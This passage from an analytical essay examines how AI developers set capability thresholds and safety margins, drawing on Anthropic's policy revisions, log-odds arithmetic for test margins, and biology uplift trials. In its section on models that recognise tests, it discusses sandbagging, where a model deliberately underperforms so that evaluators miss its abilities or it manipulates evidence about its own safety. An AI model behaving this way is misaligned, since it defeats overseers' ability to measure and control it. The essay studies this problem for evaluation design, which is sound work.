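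Other companies have since reported similar results. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it confirmed the rating about three weeks later. In October Google's summary of its tests on Gemini 4 also left several thresholds not ruled out, as the blogger Mowshowitz noted in *Gemini 4 Argon*. OpenAI's case is encouraging because direct testing settled the question. Experts had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found new flaws and combined them into working attacks. Such a test is possible for hacking because testers can use their own computers, but they can't let a model help someone release a virus.

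Assuming the worst is a good response to ambiguity as long as the safeguards are practical. Anthropic found that they were at its third level, but safeguards at the higher levels would have had to stop well-resourced governments from stealing a model. The company cited a report by the think tank RAND, which described the strictest of RAND's five security standards as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Under the 2025 rules, an inconclusive test at those higher levels could have obliged Anthropic to stop training more capable models. According to GovAI, the company also argued for the change because declaring a threshold crossed would be so burdensome that staff had an incentive not to do it.

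Anthropic dropped the fixed levels for future models. It could have kept them by defining the higher levels so loosely that it could easily meet them, but it rejected this as contrary to the policy's purpose. It now relies on its regular risk reports. Each report describes what the models can do, how someone could cause a catastrophe with them, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. Anthropic must also discuss whether it has crossed its thresholds and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. The chief executive and one other officer approve the report. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve it too.

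A written argument can include evidence that a single score leaves out, including doubts about the tests themselves, but it is harder to check. Anyone who knows a NOAEL can divide it by 100 to check a regulator's limit. Judging an argument about AI risk takes expertise and often confidential data, and Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what a good argument looks like.

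### Nine versions of one policy

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy in less than three years, five of them between February and July 2026.

| Version | Effective date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Replaced pre-specified tests with a case that the model is far enough below each threshold; added a threshold for AI research; stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided as an automatic trigger |
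| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Added a weapons threshold for help to state programmes; split the AI research threshold in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the third level of security |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite; introduced risk reports and non-binding goals |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Changed how the company applies the research threshold |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the oversight trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
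| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Reworded the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Reworded the research threshold again; required the company to disclose when it removes material from a public report |

Anthropic's policy is much easier to change than OSHA's limits. The board can change it after consulting the oversight trust, as long as the company publishes the new version by the day it takes effect and lists the differences. Anthropic has reworked the research threshold so often because, in its words, the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

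Some revisions made the policy stricter. One in 2025 added a threshold for state programmes, and version 3.2 gave more power to people outside the management. Others made it more lenient. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard in the same month that it first applied the standard. It reasoned that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that very few employees were capable of stealing the model. That may well be right, but Anthropic came up with the argument just as the requirement was about to become a burden.

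The timing proves little by itself, because people also learn most about a threshold as they get close to it. In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed, or at least clarified, its research threshold by specifying that a constant or slowing overall rate of progress would not count, however much AI was contributing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November the company declared the threshold met, based on the progress it expects from future models. It presumably would not have done so if its aim had been to avoid ever reaching the threshold.

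Reaching the threshold has milder consequences than it would have had a year earlier. If AI dramatically accelerated research, the 2025 policy would have required Anthropic to have at least enough security to stop states from stealing its models. In the current policy, Anthropic recommends about that standard of security to the industry. Its own plan includes ambitious security research, central records of its AI development and tests of its models' behaviour.

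### Learning or backing down

The two GovAI writers disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options once it believed that other companies would not match its safeguards. It could have kept its implied promise to pause and then actually paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and later used an existing escape clause, which would have tempted it to play down the extra risk. Or it could drop the promise openly, as it did. The writers prefer this to a commitment nobody would follow, and they point out that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

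They still object that, without the promise, Anthropic is more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. They also object that many companies copied its first policy and may now copy its retreat without adopting the risk reports, and that Anthropic mostly assesses its own work. They suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff or amount of money for its safety goals, a promise it could keep whatever its competitors did.

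Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He credits the company with admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, but argues that people had relied on them and that breaking them makes future agreements harder, both among AI companies and with governments. Because Anthropic can change the new policy at any time, he considers it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments." He also agrees with the commentator Peter Wildeford that if Anthropic does not at least match the rules it recommends for everyone, its experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed.

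There is some early evidence about whether the company follows its plans. One public goal was to build an internal system that finds ways around the company's biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic made that assessment itself. Outsiders were able to check a separate question, how much AI research had sped up. METR saw the unredacted version of the August 2026 risk report and thought the public version understated the speedup, according to Zinner.

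Anthropic's account of version 3.0 combines two different reasons for the change. The first is that tests could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Rewriting the thresholds is a reasonable response to this measurement problem, and OSHA's experience shows what happens when an agency can't rewrite its own. The second is that the disadvantages of stopping would be too great while competitors continued. This reason concerns how much risk to accept (premise 4), and better tests would not change it. Anthropic is open about both reasons, while the American government was less open about its reasons for ordering a review of the radiation model. But someone who agrees that the old thresholds were ambiguous does not have to agree that the company should go ahead when it can't show that a model is safe.

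Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has, or will soon have, a model that meets the research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will also delay if necessary to match their safeguards. Neither promise applies if even one careless competitor is at that level. The company would also "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

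Anthropic itself says the better remedy is for outside bodies to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough. Its policy automatically requires a full outside review if a report covers a model past the research threshold and omits information readers need to judge the conclusions. The oversight trust can also demand an outside review of any report, though Anthropic may keep that review private. Anthropic can still argue that the automatic requirement has not yet taken effect, because the November declaration rests on future models and the company does not think its newest released model has crossed the threshold.

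## Safety margins for AI tests

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, which served roughly the same purpose as the toxicologists' factor of 100. The buffer was meant to ensure that tests gave a warning while a model was still some way short of a dangerous ability. The current policy contains no such number. The European code of practice requires companies to keep a margin but lets them decide its size.

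### A buffer of six

Anthropic measured its buffer in effective compute, which is roughly the compute a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, a model trained with 10^25 operations using that method has an effective compute of 2 × 10^25. The compute thresholds in law do not adjust for better training methods. Anthropic staff estimated effective compute from general measures of performance, such as how well a model predicted unseen text.

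The company planned to test a model whenever its effective compute had grown fourfold, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. A model that scored just below the trigger at one test could have four times the effective compute by the next. With a sixfold margin, it would still be short of the feared ability, but only by a factor of 6/4, or 1.5, which would leave some room for training to continue while staff ran the tests. The company's only stated reason in the policy for choosing 6 is that it is larger than 4.

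How long such a buffer lasts depends on the speed of progress. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic gives an example where effective compute grows ninefold in a year, threefold from more computing and threefold from better algorithms. At double that rate of progress, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

| Distance in effective compute | Time at 9 times a year | Time at 81 times a year |
|---|---|---|
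| 6 (the whole buffer) | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| 4 (between two tests) | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| 1.5 (what may remain at the second test) | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |

If a test result signaled danger before the safeguards were ready, the 2023 policy required the company to pause training and investigate. If staff concluded that the test was too cautious, meaning that the true buffer was larger than 6, they could write a new test and resume training. But they could not know the true buffer without knowing how much more effective compute would make the model dangerous, and they had no dangerous model to compare it with.

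Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024, saying that the science of testing was "not currently mature enough" to support a precise buffer. Staff would instead informally estimate how further training and research would change a model's results. The company also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because frequent testing had left teams too little time to test thoroughly.

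### Months, warning scores and the European code

A company can also state its buffer as a length of time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes developers choosing a number of months and then looking for a test result that suggests the threshold is that far away. This is meant to give them time to prepare safeguards.

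If some measure of ability doubles at a steady rate, a buffer in months becomes a factor:

factor = 2^(months in the buffer / months per doubling)

Suppose the length of the tasks AI models can complete doubles every four months. A six-month buffer then requires a margin of a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, in task length. If the doubling time is really three months, the developer needs a factor of 4 to get the same six months of warning. This calculation works for task length because a task can always be longer, but it doesn't work for percentage scores, which cannot exceed 100%.

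Shah and colleagues think AI might speed up AI research so much that developers have little time to react. But they assume that ability will not leap far ahead if computing power and research effort grow gradually. If they are right on both points, a buffer in effective compute is safer than one in months, because a year's worth of progress could happen in six months. If ability can leap, neither buffer is reliable. One company policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* allows for faster progress by letting the company test more often or move its alert threshold. The reviewers scored that policy 25% on explaining how it accounts for later improvements to a model, and asked for the forecasts behind the buffer.

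Early-warning scores make the margin easier for outsiders to see. Under METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are behind the best, a developer publishes two scores. If a model scores below the lower one, the developer is confident that it has not reached the hazardous ability. The higher one is the developer's best estimate of what a hazardous model would score, and the margin is the difference between the two.

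The template leaves the threshold scores blank. Raman and colleagues suggest setting them halfway to the level of a human expert, at least for models whose weights a developer intends to publish. On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, the template lists 79% for experts and 57.4% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. "Halfway" could mean half the expert score, which is 39.5%, or the midpoint between guessing and expert performance, which is 52% if guessing scores 25%. GPT-4o exceeds both thresholds, but a model scoring 45% would exceed only the first.

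The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code of practice that covers the most advanced models, gives the most detailed official account of what a margin is for. A company that signs the code must allow for three sources of uncertainty when it decides whether a risk is acceptable: the model may improve after the assessment, the assessment may have been wrong, and the safeguards may fail. Possible errors in the assessment include weak elicitation, and the company should consider how accurate similar assessments have been. It must then describe its margins in a report to the Commission's AI Office.

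These requirements are sensible, but two companies could follow them and set very different margins. A later template from METR (2025), based on the code, also ties the margins to how uncertain the assessment is.

### A scale on which distance has meaning

A company can't divide a test score by 100 the way a toxicologist divides a dose, and subtracting ten percentage points has no fixed meaning either.

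One alternative is the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model that solves 80% of its tasks has odds of 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds is called the log-odds, and it is zero when the success rate is 50%.

| Change in score | Change in odds | Step in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 90% | 4 to 9 | 0.8 |
| 89% to 99% | 8.1 to 99 | 2.5 |

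Raising a model's score from 80% to 90% halves its failures, while raising it from 89% to 99%, also ten percentage points, cuts them to an eleventh. If a company always sets its trigger ten points below the score it considers dangerous, its margin measured in log-odds is therefore about three times as wide when that score is 99% as when it is 90%.

Exam designers use log-odds because, in the simplest statistical model of a test, the log-odds of solving a task equal the candidate's ability minus the task's difficulty. If AI tests worked this way, a safety margin would correspond to a probability of success. For example, if a dangerous task were 3 units harder than the exercises in a test, a model that solved half the exercises would succeed at the dangerous task about 5% of the time. But testers would need to know how difficult the dangerous task is on the same scale. They can estimate that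 for some kinds of hacking, but not for releasing a virus.

The scale also shows how much of a margin is needed to allow for chance. The invented hacking model solved twelve of forty exercises, which in log-odds is 0.85 below the twenty that would have triggered safeguards. If the forty exercises are a random sample of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.68 in each direction, from 18% to 46%. Most of the margin is therefore needed to allow for chance in the choice of exercises, before the company considers any other error. With 400 exercises and the same 30% success rate, the interval would extend only about 0.21 in each direction.

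A company can also make tests more informative by recording partial progress. Shah and colleagues recommend setting milestones within a long task, so that testers can see gradual improvement before a model first completes the whole task. A model that completes nine of the ten steps in a network attack is closer to the threshold than one that completes two, but both score zero if the test counts only completed attacks.

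### The errors to be covered

#### Weak elicitation

Shah and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which researchers improved results on CyberSecEval 2, a hacking benchmark, by up to 20 times, partly by giving the model tools and having it reason step by step. A percentage score can rise twentyfold only if it starts at 5% or below. In log-odds, a rise from 1% to 20% is 3.2 and a rise from 4% to 80% is 4.6, both several times the invented company's margin of 0.85.

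This was the largest improvement in one case, so it is a poor estimate of the usual gap. A careful tester in 2026 would also supply tools from the start. The case shows how misleading a careless test can be, but a company that tests well could justify a narrower margin if it had measured how much further effort improved its own results.

Nobody has a clear rule for how hard testers should try to draw out a model's dangerous capabilities before they stop. Anthropic's 2023 policy counted a model as dangerous if someone could make it dangerous with extra work costing less than 1% of what the model cost to train. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the limit was $1 million. The company later replaced this with a general requirement to match the effort expected from attackers, and the European code has a similar rule. Shah and colleagues consider a more cautious policy, putting in more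 effort than an attacker would, but think it would probably take effort away from better ways of improving safety.

Safety training can cause another error of this kind. A model may refuse a test task that it can do, and the tester may count the refusal as inability. Testers don't need a margin for this error if they use a version of the model without the safety training. The European code recommends that they have access to such a version.

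#### Larger compute budgets

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that extra computing power makes improvement after training much easier to scale for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

If results improve steadily with the budget, testers can estimate the effect of a larger one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model solves 30% of exercises with a million tokens of text per attempt, and that every tenfold increase in the budget adds 0.8 in log-odds. It would solve 49% with 10 million tokens and 68% with 100 million, so whether it reached a 50% trigger would depend on the budget. The company could test at several budgets, extrapolate to the largest one an attacker could afford, and set its margin accordingly. However, the trend may not hold outside the range that the company tested.

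#### Tools added after release

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) calls gains made after a model is trained "post-training enhancements" and recommends testing with the best ones available. An additional buffer allows for future enhancements. The paper adds that developers may need a smaller buffer if they keep monitoring what people can do with a model and respond to what they find.

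A company that runs a model on its own servers can retest it and withdraw it if necessary. If it retests every six months, its margin has to cover roughly six months of new tools, plus the time it takes to act. A company that has published a model's weights can't withdraw the model, so its margin would have to cover every tool that anyone later invents. Raman and colleagues also want margins for such models to allow for computing power becoming cheaper and more people learning how to adapt models. No fixed margin is wide enough for an unlimited period unless the danger declines as defences improve.

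#### Models that recognise tests

These errors all leave some connection between the score and the model's ability. Sandbagging, in which a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly, can break that connection. A sandbagging model could score 5% or 50% on tasks it can complete every time.

Anthropic foresaw in 2023 that a future model might conceal its abilities in some tests. By July 2026, its policy warned that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". For AI that can automate research, the policy recommends considering whether AI systems have manipulated much of the evidence about their own safety.

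For a capability threshold, the danger is that a model recognises a test and scores lower as a result. A model might recognise that an exercise is artificial and still perform at its full ability, in which case its score remains a good measure of that ability. Recognising a test may also make a model behave more cautiously, which can mislead testers about what it would do in real use without hiding what it can do.

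### What a multiplier can cover

A multiplier suits errors that vary within a range people can estimate. These include the chance effect of choosing forty exercises, the gain from a larger budget if the company has measured the trend, and progress between tests as long as it remains fairly steady. Deliberate underperformance doesn't qualify at all, and weak elicitation qualifies only in part because nobody knows the best possible score.

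Some arithmetic makes the difference clearer. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a dangerous model will hide its ability completely, and call the chance that it otherwise scores below the trigger *m*. The chance that the test misses it is

0.05 + 0.95 × *m*

With a narrow margin, *m* might be 20%, and the test would miss 24% of dangerous models. A wider margin that cut *m* to 5% would reduce the misses to just under 10%. Even with a margin so wide that *m* was almost zero, the test would still miss 5%, because a model that controls its own score can stay below any trigger except one so low that every model sets it off.

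TeGenero's monkey tests are the closest parallel in toxicology. The drug's target was apparently missing from the relevant monkey cells, so no ordinary safety factor could have made the monkey dose a good guide to a safe human dose. The solution was to test human cells instead.

AI testers also need different tests for hidden ability. One approach is to train the model further on similar tasks, where it can do well only by using the ability. Shah and colleagues regard active elicitation as a way to check that nobody has altered a model to fail tests it could pass. The European code requires testers to minimise the risk of deception and to have access, where appropriate, to the model's written reasoning and internal workings. These measures can't prove that no ability is hidden, but unlike a wider margin, they can lower the 5% in the calculation.

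The distinction matters for an exemption in the code, which lets a company skip independent testing of a new model if, among other conditions, the model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks than one already accepted as safe. The company must leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors. The exemption is reasonable when both models are trying to solve the tasks, but a wide margin doesn't help if the new model is better at recognising tests and holds back on them.

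### The data behind the margins

Toxicologists chose 100 without much data, but researchers such as Dourson and Stara later checked it against hundreds of measurements.

AI developers could do something similar for elicitation by recording each older model's score at release and the best score anyone achieved with the same weights over the following year. Suppose fifty models showed an average gain of 0.8 in log-odds, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the gains followed a normal distribution, 95% would be below 0.8 + 1.645 × 0.5, or about 1.6. A company worried about a model able to solve half of its exercises would subtract this margin and set the trigger at about 17%. On a test of forty exercises, the trigger would be seven solved, so the invented model that solved twelve would have needed the safeguards.

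The European code refers to the past accuracy of assessments, which suggests keeping this kind of record. Under METR's template, the developer would produce a related record showing how results on dangerous tasks change with more training and more elicitation. Before training a model further, the developer would use these trends to argue how much more training is safe, and a third party would have to approve the argument.

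Even good records would go out of date faster than the toxicologists'. A rat's and a person's responses to a chemical differ about as much now as in the 1950s, but a gap measured on models that answered at once may understate the gap for models that reason at length and use tools. Fifty models from a few companies also provide fewer than fifty independent cases, because the companies copy each other's methods and a new technique can improve all the models together.

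Multiplying separate factors can also count the same improvement twice. If a company allowed a factor of 3 for weak elicitation, 2 for later tools and 2.8 for six months of progress, the total would be about 17. But better tools are part of the six months of progress, so some of their effect would be included in both factors. Toxicologists had this problem when they divided the factor of 100 into parts, though they could at least measure how fast a body clears a chemical separately from how strongly its tissues react.

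### The case for a rough margin

Even when a company states no safety margin, there is some margin between its trigger and the real danger. Outsiders don't know how large it is, and it may be negative if the test is poor. Lehman and Fitzhugh's factor of 100 was also a rough guess, but it made regulators leave room for error. Because it was a number, later researchers could check how often it was too small, which they couldn't have done with an informal estimate. On this view, Anthropic should have kept its factor of 6, marked it as provisional and revised it as evidence came in.

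The main drawback of too wide a margin is that safeguards arrive early. At ninefold growth a year, a true buffer of 6 means introducing them almost ten months before the model reaches the feared ability. Starting that early is a small burden for filters on dangerous questions, but a much larger one for security that can keep out foreign governments. If the margin is so wide that every new model sets off the alarm, the company also learns little from each alarm and has a reason to look for ways around the rule.

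Anthropic fairly objects that specific methods soon become outdated, and OSHA's limits show what can happen to a provisional number that nobody updates. But that objection is a better argument for giving the number an expiry date than for having no number. The European code already requires companies to describe the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. A company could state that its factor applies for six months, to a model on its own servers, at budgets up to 100 million tokens per attempt. If a customer ran the model at ten times that budget, the company would know it had to test again.

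A rough margin is better than none for errors that a company can roughly bound. The margin becomes harmful when people treat it as protection against hidden ability, because a model that scores far below its trigger may then get less scrutiny than one that scores just above it. Before relying on the distance between the score and the trigger, the company should have to present separate evidence that the model was not underperforming.

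## Biological weapons thresholds: knowledge tests and uplift trials

Nobody can ethically test whether an AI model would help someone make a biological weapon. Developers instead measure safer activities, such as answering exam questions, writing plans, and doing laboratory work with harmless materials. Laboratory work is the closest of these to making a weapon, but it is also the slowest and most expensive to test. Two studies published in February 2026 used much the same models, one with exam questions and computer tasks and the other in a laboratory, and got very different results. Comparing them gives an unusually direct check on premise 1, that the proxy moves with the harm.

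### The two thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compared six companies' policies and found slight variations on one threshold. A model reaches it if it significantly enables people with little scientific expertise to obtain, produce or use a biological weapon, compared with other resources. As of May 2025, the companies described the people and the comparison as follows:

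| Company | Who the model would help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | People who are not experts | Other public research and tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic science or engineering background, some funding and up to a year | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Someone with few resources | Not stated |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Other public research and tools |
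| Microsoft | Someone with low skill (at its highest risk level) | Not stated |
| OpenAI | People with a basic relevant technical background | Tools of 2021 |

All six policies require the help to be "significant", "meaningful" or something similar. The Forum acknowledges that developers have to decide for themselves how much help that is. It also warns that information alone may not be enough to make a weapon, since people still need a laboratory and materials. It therefore recommends using the threshold mainly to decide when to assess a model further or add safeguards.

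Several companies have another threshold for weapons that nobody has made before. Anthropic has reworded its version more than once. In 2025, a model would have had to substantially improve what a moderately resourced state programme could do. Early in 2026, the threshold was assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic changed it again on 26 May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern", according to its log of updates.

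Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which kept the May wording, now sets the threshold at a model that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is the main barrier to new weapons. The policy describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. With the model, the team could design and use a weapon with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse, without recruiting one of the perhaps few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

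Anthropic describes the change as a clarification rather than a substantive revision, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. But a model that halved the time an expert team needed, without replacing any of the experts, could reach the old threshold and not the new one. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new wording omits routes to a weapon that don't involve substituting for experts. In August 2026, Anthropic concluded that its models may give significant help but do not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

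The old wording based the threshold on help alone, so it might have covered software that adds little danger, since almost any good research tool helps an expert team. The new wording describes the danger more exactly, but it is hard to test because only the rare specialists can judge whether a model could replace them.

### Exam questions

Questions with known answers are the easiest proxy to use. Some tests consist of biology questions with a single correct answer. Others, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, cover how to solve problems that come up in laboratory work, which is closer to what a novice would need. By 2025 the best model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on that test, even on questions in the experts' own specialities.

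A high score by a model working alone does not show what a person could do with its help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared how well biology novices did with several AI models and with only the internet. Ten people without a scientific background answered questions over two months, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds who could program typically each did one longer computer task, with or without AI. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

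On three of the eight sets of tasks, including the two in the table below, participants had to mark all the true statements in a list and no others. The lists had between four and ten statements, so someone guessing at random would succeed about 6% of the time with four statements and about 0.1% of the time with ten.

| Test | Novices with internet only | Experts without AI | Novices with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
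| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 22.2% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 31.0% | 41.3% |

Novices with AI outscored the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts had at most 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may favor the novices if the novices had more time.

Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate across all the tasks (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, so the success rate rose by a smaller factor, from about 5% to about 18%. The interval corresponds to a success rate with AI of roughly 12% to 27%. The improvement is large, though only ten people answered the exam questions.

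In one virology design task, novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without it, which is not a meaningful difference. The researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes this result less reliable. They had also given everyone the scientific paper that described the method, so nobody had to find it, which may explain why AI did not help. If so, much of the benefit of AI in such tasks comes from finding the right source, and a trial whose control group already has the source will show little uplift.

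### Written plans and the uplift ratio

In a planning trial, people write out how they would carry out a dangerous project, and experts grade the plans. This tests whether participants can combine many pieces of knowledge, but nobody has to carry out the plans.

In January 2024, OpenAI ran a trial of this kind with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Everyone could use the internet, and some also had GPT-4. GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither difference was statistically significant.

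Anthropic ran planning trials with novices for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and for Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. Zhang and colleagues report that these trials showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, and that this contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They also note that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants, so one unusually able person could noticeably change a group's average.

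Anthropic expresses the results of its trials as an uplift ratio. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define this as

uplift ratio = performance with AI / performance without AI

A ratio of 1 means no improvement. If people without AI never succeed and people with it sometimes do, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has given people an entirely new ability. They give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that might be a safety concern.

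The success rate without AI limits the ratio a trial can find. If 25% of the control group succeed, the ratio cannot exceed 4, even if everyone with AI succeeds. If 1% succeed, AI only has to raise the rate to 5% to reach a ratio of 5. Raman and colleagues also discuss a limit based on the absolute increase, set at 10 percentage points. That limit would allow the rise from 1% to 5% but not the rise from 25% to 100%. A company therefore needs to publish the control group's success rate along with any multiple it uses as a threshold.

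A defensible multiple would also have to follow from a tolerable risk level. Suppose a company decides that successful attacks must not more than double, and that novices who would use its model account for a share *s* of the successes expected without it. If the model multiplies those novices' success by *m* and changes nothing else, total successes grow by a factor of

1 + *s* × (*m* − 1)

The total doubles when *m* is 3 if *s* is one half, and when *m* is 5 if *s* is one quarter. The company would therefore set a different uplift threshold in each case, even with the same tolerance for risk, and nobody has good data on *s*.

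The graders' scores complicate this further, because a plan can be mostly right and still fail. In March 2025 Anthropic reported that even the best plan in one of its trials contained mistakes that would have made it fail. A small rise in the average score can also mean a large rise in the chance of success. Suppose a project has ten necessary steps, and the chance of getting each one right is independent of the others. If each step has an 80% chance of being right, the plan works 0.8^10, or 11%, of the time. At 90% per step, it works 35% of the time, more than three times as often, though the average score is only 1.125 times as high.

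### A trial in the laboratory

Before 2026, published trials of hands-on laboratory work were rare, and were short or had no more than about ten participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory methods. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

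From late June to late August 2025, the participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Massachusetts. They worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They got goals but no instructions, and had to pick what they needed from a list that included irrelevant items. The AI companies' safety filters were off. The people who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI.

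The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks:

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

For the three central tasks, the uplift ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The interval excludes 5, which is reassuring by the standard of Vaccaro and colleagues' example, but it does not exclude a doubling. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but far fewer people succeeded, so the trial was too small to settle whether there was a doubling. At the observed rates, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

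AI did seem to help people get further. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the group without AI. These 21 results are not independent, because the same people went through the steps in order. The AI group also finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

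The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, was one of the trial's two funders. This calls for some caution, but the researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the funders had no authority over the design. Bias in the grading is unlikely to explain the weak result.

### Why good answers did not become laboratory results

Both studies used models including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so the difference between a fourfold improvement and almost none comes mainly from the tasks and participants.

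Part of the explanation is that novices don't get the full benefit of a model's abilities. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often outscored novices using them, by 49% to 25% on one molecular biology test. Novices may not know enough to spot a wrong answer or ask a better follow-up question, as experts can. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants also had experience in testing AI models, whereas those in the laboratory trial got four hours of general training. In that trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Yet people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so heavier use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

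Practical skills may also be easier to learn by watching than by reading. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI lowered their estimates of how much it had helped them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Participants faced obstacles besides physical skill. In one task, they had to choose the right pieces of DNA, and the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner, but their requests were not correct more often. More than half of those who had only the internet managed to grow cells, which experts had expected to be difficult without a teacher.

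Some of the failures were errors of information, which AI developers are reducing, so newer models may help more than they would if hands-on skill had been the only problem. Hong and colleagues mention newer biology systems that make far fewer of these errors. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further and argue that models can already guide motivated people to develop biological weapons. They warn that counting on the need for unwritten laboratory know-how to stop people may create a false sense of security.

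The laboratory trial is evidence against their claim for novices using mid-2025 models, at least over eight weeks. It is weaker evidence about a determined group with more time. Anthropic's 2025 threshold allowed attackers a year, whereas the participants had at most 156 hours and could not study at home. But a real attempt would be harder in other ways, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project.

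For premise 1, the two studies support the limited conclusion that exam scores are related to usefulness in the laboratory, since AI seemed to give a modest benefit there too. But how much AI improves exam scores is a poor guide to how much it improves laboratory work. The exams don't meet one of the conditions for a sound analogy, because there is no tested way to convert exam results into laboratory results.

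Vaccaro and colleagues suggest building such a conversion by comparing people's performance on many related tasks. They would accept a proxy if it explained more than 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks. Such a proxy would be useful for research, but 25% is a low standard for a safety decision because nearly three quarters of the variation could remain unexplained.

### Results that arrive late

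During the laboratory trial, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, and the researchers gave participants access to both. By the time they published the results on 18 February 2026, Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4.6. A study like this takes months to plan, run and analyse, so its results will usually describe models that companies have already replaced.

Uplift trials are hard to speed up because participants need time to learn and to repeat failed attempts, and cells need time to grow. A shorter trial would also be more likely to miss a real benefit. Larger trials take longer to recruit for, but the low success rates suggest that the next trial needs to be larger, longer or easier.

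One way around the delay is to predict the uplift of a new model from its test scores. Vaccaro and colleagues propose fitting an equation to the results of earlier trials:

predicted uplift = β₁ × score on test 1 + β₂ × score on test 2 + …

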